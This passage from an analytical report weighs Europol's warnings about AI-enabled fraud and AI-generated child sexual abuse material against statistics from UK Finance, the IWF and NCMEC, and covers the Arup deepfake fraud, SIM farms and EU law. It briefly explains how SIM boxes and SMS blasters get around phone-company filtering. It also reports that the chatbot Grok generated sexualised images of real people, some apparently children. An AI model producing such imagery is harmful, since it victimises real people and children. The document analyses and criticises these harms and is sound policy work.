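Investment fraud also stands out in Britain. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reported that total payment fraud rose by 4% in 2025. Losses from unauthorised payments, mostly card fraud, fell by 5%, but losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Investment scams account for about two-thirds of that rise. AI making criminals more persuasive could explain this pattern, but so could growing interest in cryptocurrency or more fraudulent advertisements on online platforms, both of which Europol names as drivers of investment fraud.

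The number of British cases rose 11% to 4.06 million, faster than losses (Payment Expert, 2026). But UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body that collects the figures, counts cards and accounts, so one victim can appear several times. Tennant (2026), in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributed the growing scale of fraud "in large part" to criminals' use of AI. That may be true, but UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) sorts its data by type of fraud, payment and channel, and has no separate chapter on AI.

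The EU's figures also don't separate out fraud involving AI. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023.

More convincing messages won't necessarily raise losses in proportion, because defenders have AI too. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how suspicious emails were, it caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen genuine emails are far too few to show how often such a filter would block real mail, and the researchers thought AI helped attackers more than defenders.

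### The video call at Arup

The best-known deepfake payment fraud took place in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

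Hong Kong police believed the criminals had downloaded real videos in advance and added AI voices. If so, even this case did not involve the kind of live deepfake that Europol warned of a year later, although live deepfakes have surely become easier to make since then.

The Arup case shows that one successful fraud can pay for many failed attempts. The FBI's figures give a rough idea of how common such cases are. Excluding investment scams, losses from all AI-related complaints in 2025 came to about $261 million, roughly ten times what Arup lost. That total includes cloned voices, fake executives, romance scams and every other kind of AI-related fraud. There is little sign that frauds as large as Arup's are widespread, though some companies no doubt keep quiet about their losses.

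### Forty thousand SIM cards

Europol predicts "unprecedented levels" of AI fraud, but in the same chapter it says that the "primary operational evolution" in recent fraud is more sophisticated telecoms equipment.

The main example is the SIM box, a device that holds hundreds of SIM cards. A SIM farm is made up of these boxes. Online services often check new users by texting a code to their phone, so a criminal with thousands of numbers can open thousands of accounts without giving a real name. Europol says large SIM farms now underpin most online fraud. Criminals also use "SMS blasters", which imitate a mobile phone mast, push nearby phones onto the old 2G network and text them directly. The phone company never carries these messages, so it can't filter them.

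Customers of the Latvian SIM farm described in the first section used its 40,000 cards to create more than 49 million accounts, or over 1,200 per card. The phone numbers were registered to people from more than 80 countries. Most of the frauds used phishing to get into victims' email and bank accounts, but customers also used the service for extortion and migrant smuggling. Europol puts the damage at millions of euros. Even €49 million would average only one euro per account, so most of the accounts probably earned nothing. Europol's description of the case does not mention AI.

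Europol would probably reply that AI and SIM boxes reinforce each other. No call centre has enough staff to operate 49 million accounts, but AI could give each one a plausible personality and hold a conversation in the victim's language. A chatbot also needs phone numbers and accounts before it can contact anyone. The argument is good, but Europol has not yet published a case that shows AI and SIM boxes working together on this scale.

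Restricting access to phone numbers and accounts may be a good way to limit fraud. If AI makes writing scam messages almost free, numbers and accounts become the scarce resource, and they are much easier to control than chatbots. Criminals have to buy SIM cards in bulk, usually in countries with weak registration rules, and physically carry them to SIM farms. Europol warns that networks can rebuild "indefinitely" as long as they can get cards this way, and wants stricter identity checks and measures against faked caller numbers.

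British banks want something similar. Nasdaq Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the payments UK victims were tricked into making began online and another 17% through phone networks. UK Finance, which represents the banks, is calling for enforceable duties on the online and phone companies involved. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost of fraud, but these measures would work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

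## The warning about AI-generated child sexual abuse material

Europol uses the term synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes images that AI creates from scratch and real images that someone has altered with AI. Such material can be a crime in itself, whereas a fraudster who uses AI still has to get money out of somebody. This warning is easier to check than the other two because analysts outside the police can find the material and count it.

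### How the warning developed

In the 2024 IOCTA, Europol reported that cases of AI-generated child sexual abuse material had come to light in 2023 and expected such material to become prominent soon. It warned that police would have more material to sort, that real victims would be harder to identify, and that more kinds of people might become offenders because the tools require little technical skill. Europol also thought that language models might help offenders pose as children and groom victims in any language, and that offenders could threaten children with fabricated images.

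A year later, Europol went further in the EU-SOCTA, writing that AI tools had "multiplied the volume of CSAM available online". The 2026 IOCTA repeats that sentence almost word for word, along with another about the emergence of AI video. Europol's new information in 2026 was that investigators had identified platforms run by international communities of offenders, who produce synthetic material together and advise each other on quality and on avoiding the police.

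Offenders vary, and some are minors themselves. In Spain in 2023, a group of minors, some under 14, used an AI app to turn pictures of at least 22 girls into sexual images, which spread widely on social media and messaging apps. Europol treated this as cyberbullying and said the girls suffered significant psychological damage.

In the other case, a man whom police arrested in Denmark in 2024 had produced synthetic CSAM and sold access to it by subscription. For a token payment, customers got a password and entry to a community of about 1,500 members from 29 countries. Police forces from 19 countries worked on the case, and by 2025 they had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people. If all the suspects were members, police had identified fewer than one member in five.

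### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds CSAM online and works to get it removed. Its analysts assess each item against UK law, and its main AI figures cover only material realistic enough to pass for a photograph or genuine footage. The charity began monitoring AI in early 2023. That autumn it examined a dark web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI images in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. These figures cover only that forum, so they are not comparable with the later annual totals.

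The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to Jacques (2026) in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. Over the same period, the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third.

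| Period | Realistic AI images | Realistic AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | No figure |

The IWF publicised a rise of more than 26,000% in AI videos, which is correct but mostly reflects how few there were in 2024. The severity of the videos is more informative. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the worst category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos. Europol's repeated sentence about video therefore understates the year's biggest change.

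*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 40% more images in the first six months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, but 2025 was a low year. The six-month total was about 90% of the total for 2024, so the yearly rate has a little less than doubled in two years.

Counts like these depend on where analysts look and what they happen to find. According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the number of reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, while the number of images fell. The two counts can move in opposite directions because a report can lead to one image or to thousands.

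None of this supports the claim that AI has multiplied the volume of CSAM. AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. If AI had even doubled the volume, half of the images would be AI-generated.

The true share is probably higher than 1%. The IWF sees little of what offenders exchange in encrypted groups, and nothing of what they keep on their own computers. Its analysts also miss some synthetic images. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) explained that they label an item as AI-made based on signs such as obvious mistakes or the victim saying so. Good fakes have fewer mistakes, so they are harder to spot. Still, the share would have to be many times higher for Europol's sentence to be true. Europol may have evidence from seized devices, but it hasn't published any.

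### A million American reports

The largest figures come from the United States, where companies must report CSAM they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police around the world. These figures are the easiest to misread because NCMEC counts reports that mention generative AI, not AI-made images. A report may mention AI because a user asked a chatbot for abuse material, because someone uploaded a real image to an AI tool, or because a company found real images in the data it had collected to train a model.

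Such reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and to more than a million in 2025. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data for known abuse material. Amazon's reports are evidence that abuse images are common on the internet, where companies gather training data, so the 2025 total is not evidence that criminals made a million new images with AI.

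If Amazon filed 90% of a million reports, everyone else would have filed about 100,000. That is roughly 50% more than the 2024 total, compared with a fifteenfold increase in the headline figures. A 50% rise would still be bad news, but it is much closer to the IWF's figures.

### Grok

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

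The estimate for children rests on only about a hundred pictures in the sample, and age is hard to judge from a picture. "Sexualised" is also a much wider category than CSAM, because it includes people in swimwear or underwear. The 23,000 therefore can't be compared directly with the IWF's 8,029. But even if only one in ten of these images were illegal, Grok would have produced more than a quarter of the IWF's annual total in under two weeks.

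Europol's 2026 chapter on child sexual exploitation, which is based mainly on investigations from 2025, describes committed offenders who build communities and teach each other. It does not mention Grok, whose users needed no community or training.

### Evidence for each of the harms

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much police time synthetic material takes. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026), which reproduces part of a Fortune article, describes investigators as overwhelmed but gives no figures for their hours. Synthetic material makes up 1% of images, so the extra sorting is probably modest so far, although a realistic fake can take longer to assess than a known photograph because someone has to work out whether there is a child to rescue.

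Reports from companies are a separate burden. Up to 80% of investigations into child sexual abuse begin with them, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*, so large numbers of reports that police cannot act on could seriously harm this work. NCMEC said Amazon's reports were of little use to investigators because they did not show where the files came from.

The evidence on identifying victims is better. IWF analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked, because some fakes are now as grainy and badly lit as real photographs. They also often see new AI images of children who were abused years ago. An investigator could waste weeks looking for a child who does not exist, mistake a new picture of a known victim for new abuse or, worst of all, dismiss a real child as a fake. These dangers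 follow directly from what the analysts see, but no public count exists of investigations that have gone wrong in these ways.

Europol's prediction about a wider range of offenders has the most support. The Spanish suspects were schoolchildren, and Grok made the ability to create such images available to millions of people. British children are also reporting more sexual images of themselves that they believe are fake. Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. It is less clear whether the Danish platform created new offenders, since its customers may already have been collecting real material.

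Offenders may well be using AI for grooming, but the public evidence is too thin to establish it. In the introduction to its 2024 assessment, Europol wrote that offenders were already using language models in sexual extortion cases, but the outlook section of the same report says only that grooming in any language "might" become possible. In 2026 Europol said that AI was improving offenders' grooming techniques. Neither edition describes a case. The technology is probably capable of it, since the AI agents in the romance scam experiment kept up a false identity with adults for a week.

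Extortion with fabricated images does happen, and the FBI warned in June 2023 that victims, including children, had reported it. Europol cites a rise in reports to NCMEC of financial sexual extortion, from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025, but these figures cover all such extortion, with or without AI, so they don't show how often the images are fabricated. Most extortionists don't need fakes, because they trick children into sending real pictures.

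The victims also differ by sex. Boys made 95% of the sexual extortion reports to Report Remove in 2026, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, while 97% of the AI images the IWF assessed in 2025 showed girls. This suggests that sexual extortion and AI-generated imagery are still mostly separate problems, although an extortionist's fake may never reach a website where the IWF could find it.

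### The law on synthetic material

British law treats an AI image that looks like a photograph as a photograph, whether or not the child exists. Cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs fall under a separate offence. Britain has also banned adapting or distributing AI models for making CSAM, and developing a model for hyper-realistic material is punishable by up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report.

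The law is less consistent across the EU. The current directive, from 2011, covers "realistic images" of children but does not explicitly address AI. It also lets countries exempt some material that a person makes without using pictures of real children and keeps for private use. As a result, AI-generated material is not illegal in every member state. When Europol announced the arrests in the Danish case, it said that the lack of national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

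Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a revised directive on 22 June 2026. IWF (2026) explained that the directive would make it a crime across the EU to possess AI-generated CSAM, or to design, adapt or supply AI systems built to produce it. Private use had been contentious, and IWF (2025) had objected to a loophole in the Council's draft. The agreed definition covers material that people produce for themselves, according to *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*, a statement by the children's charity network ECPAT.

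Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the text agreed in June before it becomes law. WeProtect Global Alliance, an international child protection body, expected this to happen in autumn 2026. Member states must then write the text into their national laws, so a gap will remain for some time after adoption. The Grok affair also sped up work on a related ban on "nudifier" apps. On 16 June Parliament approved the ban as part of changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

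### Images that depict no real child

Hardly anyone defends altering a picture of a real child, since that child is a victim. People disagree about images in which no real child appears. The classic argument against banning them comes from the US Supreme Court, which struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography in 2002. The Court reasoned that making such images harms no child, and that the government may not ban them merely because they might encourage later abuse. It also suggested that if artificial images were indistinguishable from real ones, few producers would risk prison by abusing actual children. American obscenity law still applies to some of this material.

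Europol said in 2024 that even fully artificial material "contributes to the objectification and sexualisation of children". It added that more artificial images make real victims and offenders harder to find. The IWF also argues that viewing such images can increase the risk that a person goes on to abuse a child.

Objectification is the weakest of these arguments as a basis for criminal law, because it would apply equally to drawings and novels. The claims about viewers' behaviour conflict, and neither the IWF nor the Supreme Court offered strong evidence. If synthetic images did replace real abuse, that would be an important argument against a ban, but the IWF's figures show no sign of it, because 2025 was a record year for CSAM of all kinds.

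The practical argument is much stronger. If a realistic fake can lead police to search for a child who does not exist, or to overlook a real one, it endangers real children whatever its maker intended. This supports banning realistic images but gives little reason to ban cartoons. The Court heard a version of this argument in 2002 and rejected it, when convincing fakes were expensive and rare.

Modern AI also weakens the Court's premise that producing such images harms nobody. Offenders often train their models on images of real victims, so a picture of an imaginary child may still depend on the abuse of real children. Someone could in principle build a model without such images, and the argument would not apply to its output. But an investigator usually cannot tell from a single picture which kind of model made it.
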